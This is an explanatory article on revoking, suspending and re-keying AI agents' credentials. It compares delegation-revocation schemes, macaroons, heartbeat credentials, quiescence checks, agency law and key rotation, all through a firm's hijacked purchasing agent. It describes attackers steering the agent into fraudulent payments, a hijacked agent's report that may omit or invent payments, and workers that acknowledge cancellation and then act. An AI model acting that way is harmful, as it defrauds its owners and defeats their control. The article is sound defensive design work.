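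The reason for a revocation should also determine what happens to the agents further down. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, give the example of an employee who moves to another job. The people to whom that employee gave access should normally keep it, but if the employee abused the access, it makes sense to remove theirs too. They build on an older classification with three choices:

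- A local revocation affects only the direct recipient, and the revoker takes over the recipient's delegations. A global one also removes access that depended on the recipient.
- A weak revocation leaves grants from other people alone. A strong one also cancels grants from people whose own authority depends on the revoker.
- A deletion removes the grant. A negative authorisation blocks it temporarily, much like a suspension.

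VERA's rule corresponds to a weak, global deletion. If the firm were replacing the purchasing agent with a newer version, a local revocation would be less disruptive, because the purchasing department would take over the delegations to the quote sub-agent and the specialist. After a hijacking, a local revocation would be a mistake, because the attacker might have created new sub-agents and the department would be authorising them directly.

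A strong revocation by purchasing wouldn't stop the hijacked specialist either, because legal's authority doesn't depend on purchasing. To stop it, legal has to withdraw its delegation too, or someone with power over the whole agent has to act.

The firm should also check any agent that took instructions from the hijacked one. If legal had authorised the translation agent directly, it would keep its access after the specialist was removed, but it might still be carrying out the attacker's instructions. The firm should suspend it until someone has reviewed its work.

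### Keeping a record of each delegation

All of these decisions require a record of who authorised whom. *ResidualAuth* quantifies the information that a list of current permissions leaves out. For *N* agents under one root, at least 2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2) different sets of delegations can give identical access now but should give different access after some future revocation. That is 1,024 possibilities for five agents and about 35 trillion for ten. Recording which of those 35 trillion is the true one takes only 45 bits, so storage is not a good reason to omit the record.

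An AI model working from a summary is a poor substitute for such a record. The researchers gave four open-weight models pairs of cases with the same current permissions and the same revocation, but opposite correct answers. With only a short automatic extract of the event history, each model got both cases right in at most two of 16 pairs. When the researchers also supplied the correct decision from a trusted source, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. The firm should therefore have its token server work out who loses access, rather than rely on an agent's memory.

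### Tokens that agents narrow and pass on offline

South and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that requesting each sub-agent's token from the token server simplifies revocation, because the server stays in control, but delays each delegation. Macaroons and a similar format called Biscuits avoid the delay by letting an agent delegate without contacting the server, so the server has no record of the delegation.

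In a macaroon, the server uses a secret key to compute a code from the token's contents. To add a restriction, the holder uses that code as the key for computing a new code from the restriction, then passes on only the new one. A service that has the server's secret key can repeat the whole calculation to check the token, but the recipient can't work backwards to remove a restriction.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a macaroon for reading the supplier database until midnight. The agent adds the restriction "prices only" and gives the restricted macaroon to the quote sub-agent, which adds "freight only" and passes it to the haulage company's agent. The token server took no part in either step, so it has no record of the haulage agent's token. South and colleagues call revocation in such systems a largely unsolved problem, with no clear way to send a withdrawal directly down the chain.

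Every narrowed copy carries the original macaroon's identifier, so the firm can still cancel the original and all its copies if the database gateway checks that identifier against a revocation list. But this also cuts off the purchasing agent and the quote sub-agent. The firm could cancel the freight agent's copy alone only if the quote sub-agent had added a unique identifier before passing the token on, and the firm knew what it was.

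*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that services check an agent's full ancestry. A service refuses any agent with a revoked ancestor, even if the agent was offline when the ancestor was revoked and returns later with a saved credential. However, the scheme allows each agent only one parent, so it can't represent a specialist agent that two departments share.

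Because recall is unreliable, South and colleagues recommend limiting how many times a credential can be used. With offline tokens, the limit has to apply to the combined uses of the original and all its copies.

### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

Another approach is to make a sub-agent's credential work only while its parent keeps proving that it is still running. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes that the parent sign a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds and send it to its sub-agents.

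When the quote sub-agent calls the database, it attaches the latest signed heartbeat from its parent, the purchasing agent, and signs the request with its own key. The gateway checks both signatures, confirms that the sub-agent's credential belongs to that parent, and refuses the call if the heartbeat is too old. It needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. The firm can therefore stop the sub-agents by shutting down the purchasing agent, without contacting the gateway.

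Deochake's limit on how long a sub-agent can keep working after its parent stops is

*W*z ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε

where *W*max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the gateway's. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and a ten-second interval, the limit is 40 seconds plus any clock error. A sub-agent making two calls a second could make about 80 more calls in that time.

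Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings. In a test with shorter settings and a limit of 20 seconds, stopping the top agent in a four-level tree of 49 agents cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. In another test, five agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made 48 calls in about 12 seconds after their parent stopped, and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour.

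The 90-fold improvement Deochake reports compares 40 seconds with the full life of a one-hour token. The improvement is only 15-fold against the purchasing agent's ten-minute payment token, and a pushed notice that arrives in 30 seconds is faster still. Heartbeats are most useful when the gateway has lost contact with the issuer, because a pushed notice wouldn't arrive.

The main drawback is that the gateway can't distinguish a revoked parent from a broken connection. If the purchasing agent's heartbeats fail to reach its sub-agents for 40 seconds, all of them lose access, even though nobody has done anything wrong. The same happens if the purchasing agent crashes. Occasional lost messages matter much less. In a simulation that dropped 10 percent of heartbeats at random, gateways refused 0.15 percent of legitimate attempts, and sending each heartbeat by two routes cut that to 0.01 percent.

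The purchasing agent could also sign ten minutes of heartbeats in advance so that its sub-agents can keep working through a longer outage. But the sub-agents could then also keep working for up to ten minutes after the firm shut down the purchasing agent, unless the firm could reach the gateways to cancel that agent's key.

Heartbeats don't help if a thief steals the parent's signing key, because the thief can keep producing valid heartbeats. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware and acknowledges that cancelling a stolen key requires a message to the gateways. The 40-second limit also starts only when the parent stops, so it excludes the time the firm takes to notice a problem.

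Stopping a single sub-agent is harder than the paper suggests. The parent is supposed to stop sending it heartbeats, but the published algorithm produces the same heartbeat for every sub-agent, so the excluded one can get a copy from another and pass every check. Putting the recipient's identifier in each heartbeat would fix this. The parent would then have to sign a separate heartbeat for each sub-agent, but at the speeds Deochake measured, signing 1,000 would take about 50 milliseconds.

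The parent derives each sub-agent's private key from its own keys, so it can sign as any of its sub-agents. This also weakens the chain of accountability, because a request with a valid signature from the quote sub-agent could have come from the purchasing agent. Letting each sub-agent generate its own key would avoid this problem.

Deochake's design gives each agent one parent, so the shared specialist would need two credentials. One would depend on heartbeats from the purchasing agent and the other on heartbeats from a system that legal runs. If the purchasing agent stopped, the first credential would lapse, but the specialist could keep working for legal with the second. For a contract that needs both departments' approval, the gateway could require both credentials, each with a fresh heartbeat.

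## What a suspended or revoked agent can still do

Suppose that by 10:01 on Thursday night every gateway blocks requests from the purchasing agent and its sub-agents. On Friday morning a supplier may still ship an order and a bank may still send a payment, because the agent requested both earlier. In this case nobody chose to let the agent's actions continue, but an owner may also deliberately let a suspended agent keep some authority, for instance so that it can report on unfinished work.

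### Work that outlives the credential

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a September 2026 preprint, Zhu and Wang list the things that can carry an agent's authority forward after its credential has gone. The purchasing agent could leave behind:

- a queued task, such as Friday's payments, which a separate program will send even if the agent is off
- a scheduled job, such as a reorder that runs every Monday
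- a reservation, such as 400 bearings that a supplier is holding in the firm's name
- a callback, such as a message from a supplier's system that triggers a purchase when an item is back in stock
- an operation that a provider (an outside service acting on the agent's request) has already accepted, such as a bank transfer

The usual signs that an agent has stopped don't show whether work it already submitted can still run. In Zhu and Wang's main example, an operator cancels a task and gets a success reply, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's program exit. But a queue had already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker program elsewhere can still use that message to turn a reservation into a purchase. Some services check the token only when they accept a job, so revoking it later doesn't stop the job.

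The success reply is also weak evidence that the work has stopped. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, both treat cancellation as a request, so the other side can accept it while the underlying work continues.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm when other systems depend on work that isn't listed in any queue. The opinion piece in Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that updates a customer record that a renewal system reads every Monday. If someone deletes the agent, the renewal system will eventually send a quote based on old data.

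### How two products treat a suspended agent

According to GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for an access-management product, suspending an agent blocks new delegations to it. Its existing tokens are self-contained, however, and work until they expire. The same is true of permanent revocation, which GDP Labs calls a "kill switch". If the purchasing agent had received a one-hour token at 9:55 p.m. and been suspended at 10:00, the token would still work until 10:55, even if the agent were permanently revoked at 10:15. GDP Labs recommends short token lifetimes for this reason.

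AgentValet, a proxy between agents and the services they use, reads the agent's status on every request, so the agent's next call after a suspension fails, as AgentValet's *Suspend or reactivate an agent* explains. The signature still verifies, but the proxy refuses the call before checking permissions and logs the reason as "agent_suspended". The agent's software can show the refusal to its user.

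The two products also differ in how easy it is to reactivate an agent. GDP Labs leaves reactivation out of its ordinary interface to prevent accidents. In AgentValet, the same button suspends and reactivates an agent. Reactivation resets the agent's failure count to zero, even if the proxy suspended it automatically after three failures and nobody has fixed the cause.

AgentValet's approach is much better for a suspected hijacking, provided that all of the agent's calls go through the proxy. But checking each new call doesn't cancel an order that a supplier has already accepted. Ascend's product documentation, *Agent Lifecycle Management*, warns operators to account for operations in progress before they suspend an agent, because suspension immediately blocks its pending and future actions.

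### Showing that a withdrawn grant can do nothing more

Zhu and Wang propose a way to show that none of this leftover work can still take effect, a goal they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. The root is the source of a grant, such as the purchasing department, and quiescence means the withdrawn grant can't cause any new action. The agent may keep running under someone else's grant.

Suppose the purchasing department withdraws its grant to the purchasing agent at 10:00 p.m. The procedure then has four steps:

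1. **Retire the grant.** The firm's ledger marks the current version of the grant as retired and fixes a list of every provider and message channel that could hold work under it. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under that version. Work that the agent has already started can still go ahead.
2. **Install a barrier at each provider.** Each provider begins refusing any action that relies on the retired version. If the payment service installs its barrier at 10:00:20, it refuses a payment that arrives five seconds later. If it accepted a payment at 10:00:10, it must produce a signed receipt for it.
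3. **Account for the remaining work.** Each provider reports what it holds under the retired grant, including anything it has sent to or received from another provider.
4. **Return a verdict.** A verifier combines the reports and decides whether the grant can still cause anything to happen.

In the second step, the order of entries in the provider's own log determines whether a payment came before the barrier, so the firm and the provider don't need to agree on the exact time.

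The third step has to cover messages in transit. Suppose a freight broker sends a booking to a haulage company and closes its own file, and the haulage company checks its inbox just before the booking arrives. Both can truthfully report no open work, but a lorry may still turn up. To prevent this, every transfer gets a unique identifier, and the reports must show exactly one outcome for it: the recipient accepted it, a barrier stopped it, or it expired. Comparing the totals sent and received wouldn't be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

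| Verdict | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | The retired grant can cause no new action at any provider on the list |
| Not quiescent | Something is still live, such as an open reservation |
| Indeterminate | Some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory |

If one provider reports an open reservation and another doesn't reply, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the known problem takes priority. A verdict other than "quiescent" never becomes "quiescent" just because time passes. A provider that stays offline can therefore delay a "quiescent" verdict indefinitely, and the firm has to decide how to operate in the meantime.

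A payment that the provider accepted before its barrier still stands after a verdict of "quiescent". Cancelling or refunding it is a new action that needs its own authority.

#### Moving shared work to another grant

Some of the remaining work may be worth continuing. For example, the specialist agent's export of supplier records can move to legal's grant if that grant covers it. The verifier won't treat the export as settled until it has moved.

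The move must use the current version of legal's grant, and the record of the move works only once, so nobody can use it to keep a different task running.

#### The tests

Zhu and Wang tested the scheme with 17 scripted cases. In the most informative ones, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the operator tried to cancel it. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

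| What the operator did | Cases | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and retired the grant | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the grant and installed the barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

Retiring the grant without a barrier did not affect an action that was already scheduled. The barrier also worked after a restart and when a second program had loaded its data before the grant was retired. When a provider's evidence was missing, the verdict stayed "indeterminate".

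All 17 cases matched the outcomes the researchers had specified. A separate checking program they wrote rejected all 44 records they had falsified. But the actions were inert entries in a local file, and no outside provider took part. The tests show that the software follows its design and that the barrier is what stops a late action, but they can't show how many real payment services or suppliers could install one.

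#### Providers that reveal nothing

The scheme can't report that a provider is "quiescent", meaning it has no work left to do, if the provider offers no way to list pending work, block it or confirm that it has ended. Zhu and Wang prove this by comparing a provider that has nothing left to do with one that holds a delayed callback that will place an order next week. Everything the firm can observe is the same in both cases. The correct answer is therefore "indeterminate", because a verifier can't report the first provider as quiescent without wrongly reporting the second as quiescent too.

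Many small suppliers, such as those that take orders by email, can't install a barrier, and their computer systems can't produce a signed account of what they hold. The firm can phone and ask, which is often good enough for a small order, such as a box of bearings. It can also put an expiry date on every order and reservation, but that helps only if the supplier honours the date.

A full deployment would require every provider to adopt the scheme, which is unlikely soon. But the firm controls its own payment queue, so it can still use part of the scheme. It can have the queue recheck the agent's grant just before each payment leaves, which would have stopped Friday's payments.

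### What a suspended agent should keep

Most of the leftover powers described so far are mistakes to fix. A few are worth keeping, because an agent that can do nothing is harder to investigate and may leave a purchase half finished.

A suspended or revoked agent should usually still be able to prove its identity. In AgentValet, the proxy can still recognise a suspended agent's signature, so the log shows which agent made each refused call. This would be useful evidence if, for example, an agent attempted forty payments overnight. Some services may treat a valid signature as permission to act, so the firm should confirm that each one also checks the agent's status.

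Other people need to identify the agent too. In Hood's proposal, looking up a suspended agent returns an error and the agent's state instead of its identity document. That document names the organisation responsible for the agent and can give the address of its audit log. A supplier that has just received a strange order from the agent needs this information. The registrar could safely keep publishing the owner's name and a contact address during a suspension.

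A suspended agent should also be able to look up its own status. Otherwise, it may assume its calls are failing because of a temporary fault and keep retrying. MadaHub's *Agent Lifecycle*, a specification for messaging between agents, lets an agent with no open channels check its status. A quarantined agent loses all its protocol tools, though its program may keep running.

It is reasonable to let the agent also read its list of unfinished tasks, which it may need to explain where each one stands. It shouldn't be able to read suppliers' bank details or the investigators' notes, because an attacker who controls the agent may see anything it can read.

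The agent can report to staff through a channel where it can add messages but not edit or delete them. Staff should check the report against the providers' records, because a hijacked agent might leave out a fraudulent payment, or invent an urgent one and ask somebody to approve it.

### Stopping or finishing a half-completed purchase

It is harder to decide whether the agent should also finish its work. Suppose that at 9:50 Thursday night the purchasing agent reserved the 400 bearings until noon on Friday and paid a non-refundable $1,000 deposit. Two seconds before the 10:00 suspension, it sent the remaining $3,800, but it had received no reply when the gateways began refusing its requests.

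An abrupt stop prevents the agent from doing anything worse, but leaves the firm unsure whether the payment went through. If staff assume it failed and send it again, the firm may pay twice. If they wrongly assume it succeeded, the firm loses the deposit and perhaps a day's production.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes the same problem for an agent allowed to buy one item. After a timeout, the first purchase may already have gone through, so a retry could buy a second. The remedy is to record which operations have reserved or used part of the limit, and under which version of the grant. In this case, the $3,800 should keep counting against the firm's purchasing budget until the payment service confirms what happened. Any wind-down should therefore start by looking up the order's reference number with the payment service.

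If the payment failed, a member of staff should confirm the supplier's bank details by phone and pay the balance, even if the purchase is urgent. The alert on Thursday was about a payment to an unfamiliar account, so the agent shouldn't make payments of any kind until the firm has investigated. If the firm had suspended the agent to read its logs, it would be sensible to give the agent a single-use permission to pay up to $3,800 for that order, to the account already on file, before noon. The firm could lose at most $3,800, and the money would go to a supplier it knows.

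Help Net Security's article suggests sorting unfinished work by whether anyone can undo it. A half-written draft contract can wait or be discarded, but a payment already sent for processing needs immediate attention. For longer commitments, Vibe Agent Making, which publishes a proposed protocol for agents' life cycles, describes transferring an agent's contracts to a successor, with rules for notifying the other parties and getting their consent.

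Hood's protocol has no state designed for a supervised wind-down. A suspended agent refuses all traffic, while a deprecated agent keeps the full authority it had before. If a firm wants something in between, its token server has to limit the agent's permissions to the few steps needed to finish its work before the agent is suspended. That suits a planned retirement, but if the firm suspects a hijacking, it should suspend the agent first and have someone else finish the work.

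*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes writing the wind-down into the contracts between organisations that deal with each other's agents. The paper describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which software enforces such contracts at the moment an agent acts. Where stopping an agent completely would cause a large loss, AULA can instead narrow what the agent may do. The parties can also agree on notice periods, or time to fix a breach, that must pass before a revocation takes effect.

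Those notice periods are useful in a commercial dispute, but if the purchasing agent's contract required 24 hours' notice for every revocation, a thief would have a day to use the agent's credentials. The notice period can depend on the reason for the revocation, and the contract should require none for a suspected compromise.

### When the firm is still bound by the agent's acts

The law of agency has long allowed a limited wind-down. The Principles of International Commercial Contracts, published by the intergovernmental body UNIDROIT (2016), allow an agent whose authority has ended to do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal, the person it acts for. The official commentary gives the example of an agent who has bought perishable goods and then learns that the principal has died. The agent may still resell the goods or put them in a warehouse. A gateway can't judge what is necessary,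 so a firm that wants its AI agent to be able to take such steps has to define them in advance.

A bigger problem for the firm is that suppliers who had no notice of the suspension or revocation may still hold it to the agent's deals. The legal basis is apparent authority, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, because of something the principal said or did. Under section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), apparent authority can outlast the agent's actual authority and ends only when that belief is no longer reasonable. The Restatement summarizes US common law and courts often follow it, but it is not a statute.

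German law has a similar, binding rule. Under section 170 of the Civil Code, which lexmea's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* reproduces, authority that a principal has declared to a third party remains in force towards that party until the principal notifies it that the authority has ended. A third party that knew or should have known that the authority had ended can't rely on this protection.

The 1879 English case *Drew v Nunn* illustrates the principle. A husband had let a trader believe that his wife could buy goods on his behalf. When he became insane, her actual authority ended, but she kept ordering from the trader, who did not know of his insanity. The court held the husband liable for the goods.

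Suppose the firm told a supplier in March that its purchasing agent could place orders of up to $5,000. At 10:05 on Thursday night, five minutes after the suspension, the agent emails the supplier an order for $4,000. No gateway checks the email, and the supplier hasn't heard about the suspension. If the agent were a human employee, the firm would probably be bound by the order. The supplier's position would be much weaker if its system had checked the agent's status and received the reply "suspended."

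#### Does this apply to software?

The rules on agency were written for people and organisations. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and Kleinberger (2011) states in a law textbook that a computer program can't be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. The firm might therefore argue that its purchasing software never had any authority, apparent or otherwise.

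That argument probably wouldn't help the firm much. The Restatement's definition of apparent authority covers "an agent or other actor", and a court could also treat the software as a tool the firm used to place the order. Most US states have a law that allows software to form a contract without human review. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case was about wrong information on fares, so it doesn't settle what happens after a revocation, but it suggests that a company can't easily avoid responsibility for what its software does.

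The supplier also has nobody else to claim damages from. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a person who acts as an agent without authority can owe the third party damages, but software has no money to pay them.

#### What counts as notice

The firm can limit its liability by telling its suppliers about the suspension, but whether the notice is sufficient depends on how the firm gives it. In one of UNIDROIT's examples, a company announces a branch manager's authority in a local newspaper and later announces in the same paper that it has withdrawn that authority, which is sufficient notice to customers in that city. In another, a retailer has repeatedly ordered goods through a sales representative whose company goes bankrupt, and the legally required publicity about the bankruptcy isn't sufficient notice to the retailer on its own. Under section 171 of the German code, in LawEuro's English translation,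 authority that the principal has announced continues until the principal withdraws the announcement in the same way.

An entry in an agent registry may not be enough notice for a supplier that has never used the registry. If the firm introduced the agent to suppliers by email, it should also email those suppliers when it suspends the agent.

The firm should also hold payment on any invoices for orders placed after the suspension. A principal can adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which the law calls ratification. In another of UNIDROIT's examples, a buyer does so by paying the bill without objecting. If an accounts program automatically paid for Thursday's 10:05 order, the firm could lose its chance to dispute it.

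*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes handling notice through both the contract and the software. AULA would send each revocation to a checkpoint at every trading partner, and the checkpoint would then refuse the agent. The contract could require the partner to check the agent's authority before each deal, and could provide that a revocation sent this way counts as notice from the time it is recorded. The contract would also specify who bears any loss that arises after a revocation but before it reaches the partner. A log would record when the firm revoked the authority, when each checkpoint received the message, and what the checkpoint refused afterwards.

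This would settle many disputes between companies with such a contract. The weak point is when notice takes effect. If the firm's system records a revocation at 10:00 and a supplier's checkpoint is offline until 10:30, the supplier would be treated as having had notice for half an hour before it could know about the revocation. A supplier with enough bargaining power would insist that notice count only from receipt. The firm would then carry the risk during the exposure window, which is fairer because it chose to deploy the agent and can shorten the window.

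A contract also can't bind companies that haven't signed it. The paper acknowledges that a registry entry would count as notice to everyone else only if legislation made it so. Until then, a supplier that hasn't signed and receives an order from the suspended agent can still argue that it wasn't told about the suspension.

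## Re-issuing a credential to the same agent under a new key

If a thief copies the purchasing agent's private key, the firm has to revoke that key. The firm may have no complaint against the agent itself and may want it working again the same day under a new key. Suppliers then need to know they are dealing with the same agent, and an investigator needs to be able to trace last month's orders to it.

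### Renewal, re-keying and a new identifier

RFC 3647, a 2003 IETF guide that certificate authorities use to structure their written policies, distinguishes three ways to issue a holder a new certificate. Renewal keeps the same key and other details, re-keying certifies a new key, and modification changes details other than the key. The holder keeps the same identity in all three, but an agent that gets a new identifier counts as a different agent in the records, even if it runs the same software.

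| | Key | Agent identifier | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Same | Same | The certificate is about to expire |
| Re-keying | New | Same | The key is old, or someone may have copied it |
| New registration | Usually new | New | The registrar has revoked the old identifier |

Renewal is the wrong response to a theft, because the thief's copy of the key works with the new certificate too.

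Hood uses "renewal" more loosely. A renewed certificate keeps the agent identifier and a reference to the event that activated the agent. It gets a new serial number and new dates, and it may or may not have a new key. An auditor who sees a renewal therefore has to compare the old and new certificates' public keys to find out whether the old key is still in use.

In Hood's scheme, the registrar must refuse a certificate whose permissions exceed those in the agent's founding record. If the purchasing agent's founding record doesn't cover booking freight, the firm can't add that permission with a new certificate. The firm needs a new founding record, and therefore a new identifier.

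### How the identifier determines what a new key means

In Fernandez's protocol, an agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, so anyone can confirm that a key and an identifier belong together without asking a registrar. But a new key always produces a new identifier, which the protocol treats as a new agent. If the firm replaced the purchasing agent's key on December 1, the November orders would be under one identifier and the December orders under another.

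Hood abandoned a similar design in the May 26, 2026 version of the certificate draft in favour of hashing the founding record, called the Agent Genesis. In the base protocol (Hood, 2026), this record lists the owner, the permitted types of action, the date of issue and the registrar's public key, among other things. It doesn't include the agent's own key, so the agent can change keys without affecting the record or the identifier.

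Fane's protocol forms an agent's identifier from the first eight hexadecimal digits of a hash of the agent's public key, and it expects agents to change their keys periodically. It doesn't specify whether the identifier changes too. Presumably it stays the same, so it no longer matches the agent's current key after the first change.

Eight digits are also too few to prove an agent's identity. They allow about 4.3 billion identifiers, so an attacker with an ordinary computer could probably take less than a day to find a key pair that matches a chosen agent's identifier. Among about 77,000 agents, there is a roughly even chance that two share an identifier by accident. Fane uses the identifier only as a label and guards against impersonation by making the relying party compare the agent's key with the one in the registry.

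An identifier computed from an agent's first key can still identify the agent after the key changes, if everyone keeps using that identifier. ATP's *AIP-03* (2026), a draft specification for agent identities recorded on a blockchain, treats an agent's successive keys as a chain and recommends indexing revocations by the fingerprint of the first key.

### What a relying party must check

When an agent's identifier comes from a founding record, the agent's key no longer proves the identifier. Hood requires checking the founding record's hash and signature. This check catches a forged or altered record, but it doesn't show that the key in the certificate belongs to the agent.

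For example, an attacker might persuade a careless certificate authority to sign a certificate containing the attacker's key and the purchasing agent's identifier. A supplier that trusts this authority fetches the purchasing agent's genuine founding record. The hash matches and the registrar's signature is valid, so the attacker passes every step. The risk is realistic because Hood invites existing certificate authorities to issue agent certificates, so different companies may sign the certificate and the founding record.

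The supplier can close this gap by accepting certificates only from the registrar that signed the founding record, or from issuers that the registrar has approved. It can also compare the certificate with the fingerprint in the agent's identity document, which the registrar can sign. Hood recommends including that fingerprint but doesn't require it. The document can hold only one fingerprint, so while the agent has both an old and a new certificate, one will fail the comparison.

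### What keeps the chain of accountability whole

A stable identifier is only part of what an investigator needs after a change of key.

| What must survive the change | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The agent identifier | Orders from before and after the change seem to come from two agents |
| A link from the old key to the new one that a thief of the old key couldn't forge | Nobody can tell the agent's new key from the thief's |
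| The old public keys, with the dates when each was in use | Nobody can verify the orders that the agent signed earlier |
| Suspensions, restrictions and trust scores | The agent escapes them by changing its key |
| The recorded owner | Suppliers can recognise the agent but don't know who is answerable for it |

Restrictions on an agent remain in force after re-keying only if they are attached to its identifier. A supplier that blocks the purchasing agent by its key fingerprint will let it back in after the next re-keying. Under Fernandez's protocol, a block on the identifier also fails, because the identifier changes with the key. The temporary lockout that follows three refused requests would apply only to the old identifier.

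Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoulAuth*, describe two requirements for a long-lived agent's identity. A change of key must not create a new agent, and later changes to the records must not alter which agent the system holds responsible for past events. A log can easily fail the second requirement if it records only an account number for each order and looks up the agent in a current table, because reassigning the account then makes the old orders appear to be the new agent's. Writing the agent identifier into each entry at the time of the event prevents this. Wang and colleagues report that their open-source software implements the design only partly, and one of the gaps is in how it attributes past events.

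Changing an agent's owner is awkward in Hood's scheme because the founding record names the owner, and any edit to that record produces a new identifier. If the firm sold its purchasing division along with the agent, the buyer could register the agent again and lose its history, or leave the firm's name in the founding record. Hood also allows the separate identity document to name an owner, and that name takes precedence if it differs from the one in the founding record. The agent could then keep its identifier after the sale, but its two documents would name different owners as answerable for it.

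A dated list of owners would be better, since an investigator needs to know who owned the agent when it placed a particular order. Archived certificates could serve as that list. Hood's certificates name the owner, and *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes a certificate field that also names the owner.

Hood also plans a public log that lists each certificate's serial number, agent identifier, owner, issue date and revocation status. An auditor could use it to put an agent's certificates in order. But these fields don't include the public key, so the auditor would still need the archived certificate to verify an old signature. The log wasn't yet running when Hood published the June 2026 draft.

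### When a thief has the old key

For routine re-keying, the agent can use its old private key to sign a request containing its new public key. This method, which RFC 3647 gives as an example, needs no staff time. If the old private key has been stolen, the method fails because the thief can sign the same kind of request.

Suppose a thief copies the agent's key on Monday. On Tuesday the thief asks the registrar to accept a new key that only the thief holds. On Wednesday the firm discovers the theft and submits its own new key. Both requests have valid signatures from the old key, so the registrar can't use the signatures to tell which request is genuine. Accepting whichever arrives first favours the thief, who knows about the theft before the firm does.

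#### The issuer vouches for the new key

The registrar can instead identify the firm without relying on the old key. RFC 3647 gives repeating the original identity check as an example for re-keying after a revocation. The registrar might phone the firm on a number already on file and have two authorised employees read out the new key's fingerprint.

Re-issuing a credential under a new key is only as secure as the identity check. An attacker who takes over the firm's account with the registrar, or fools its support staff, can get a certificate for a key the attacker chooses. Criminals do something similar when they persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card.

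Neither Hood nor Fane specifies how to authenticate a request for a new key. Hood suggests that a future protocol could automate this by testing whether the applicant controls the founding record, or whether the owner has authorised the request. The owner's authorisation is the more useful test. Relying parties can download the founding record, so having a copy doesn't prove that the applicant controls it.

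Hood lets either the registrar or the agent generate the new key pair. The agent should generate it, because the registrar may otherwise keep a copy of the private key, and the firm could later disown an order by blaming the registrar.

#### The agent commits to its next key in advance

KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), a design for identifiers that don't depend on a central issuer, uses a method called pre-rotation. For the purchasing agent, it would work as follows:

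1. The firm generates two key pairs, A and B. It publishes A's public key and a hash of B's public key in the agent's first record, and stores B's private key offline.
2. The agent signs its orders with A.
3. To replace A, the firm publishes B's public key and a hash of a third key, C, and signs this new record with B.
4. Anyone can hash B's public key and confirm that the result matches the hash in the first record.

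A thief who steals key A can sign orders with it but can't replace it with their own key. The thief's key won't match the published hash, so the registrar doesn't have to decide who is telling the truth.

The protection depends on storing B separately. If A and B are on the same server, a thief will probably get both. If the firm loses B, it can't replace A by this method, and a fallback through the registrar's support staff would bring back the risk that an attacker fools them. Even with pre-rotation, the thief can use A until relying parties learn of the replacement.

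Someone who steals B after the firm has started using it could publish a rival version of the record, in which B commits to the thief's key instead of C. KERI addresses this with witnesses, which are independent servers that keep the first version they receive and can expose a conflicting one.

#### The owner destroys the identity

ATP offers a harsher remedy in which any unexpired key in the chain, including one the agent no longer uses, can permanently revoke the whole identity. An old key can't appoint a successor, so an attacker who steals one can destroy the identity but not take it over. ATP claims this is true of any stolen key, but in one of the draft's examples, an owner who has lost control of the identity under coercion uses an old key to destroy it, so a takeover is evidently possible until the owner acts.

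Every additional key also adds another way to destroy the identity. With three successive identities of two keys each, a thief needs only one of the six keys to destroy it. Expiry dates reduce the number of usable keys. Even so, destroying the identity is a last resort for the purchasing agent, since the firm would have to start again with a new one.

### Routine overlap and emergency replacement

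In a routine key change, the old and new keys usually both work for a while so that services have time to get the new one. Fane's default overlap is seven days. Fernandez allows an overlap of up to seven days for the keys institutions use to sign tokens and audit records. Hood sets no separate overlap period, but an agent that renews a 90-day certificate at the recommended 80 percent of its life holds two valid certificates for about 18 days.

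A seven-day overlap is longer than many systems need. The overlap has to cover the time the new key takes to reach every gateway, plus the time until everything signed with the old key expires. The firm's token server signs ten-minute tokens, so if every gateway downloads the server's keys once a day, an overlap of a day and ten minutes is enough.

If a thief has a copy of the old key and the firm doesn't know, the thief can keep using it during the overlap. At two calls a second, the thief could make about 1.2 million calls in seven days. The firm should therefore revoke the old certificate as soon as the agent has connected to each service with the new one, even if some of the overlap remains.

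A key known to be stolen should be replaced immediately. Fernandez allows no overlap between the old and new keys when an institution's key is compromised. Fane has no separate procedure for replacing an agent's stolen key, and lists confirmed compromise as grounds for permanently revoking the agent. A provider that wanted to keep the agent could set the configurable overlap to zero and register a new key.

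Immediate replacement interrupts the agent's work. Some services use pinning, accepting only the certificate or key they have stored for an agent. They will refuse the new key until someone updates the stored value, and they may keep accepting the stolen one if they don't check for revocation. The firm should know which suppliers pin the agent's key and call them first.

Hood's revocation notice may also end sessions that use the replacement certificate. In one passage, gateways end every session under the agent's identifier, while in another they end only those that used the revoked certificate. If a gateway follows the broader rule, an agent that has already reconnected with its new certificate will have to connect again.

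### Signatures made before the theft

An order that the agent signed in October is still genuine after a thief steals the key in November. A supplier may need to prove this in a dispute, so the registrar should keep the old public key to verify past signatures but refuse it for new connections. It is difficult to establish when the agent signed the order, because a thief can sign a new order in November and date it October.

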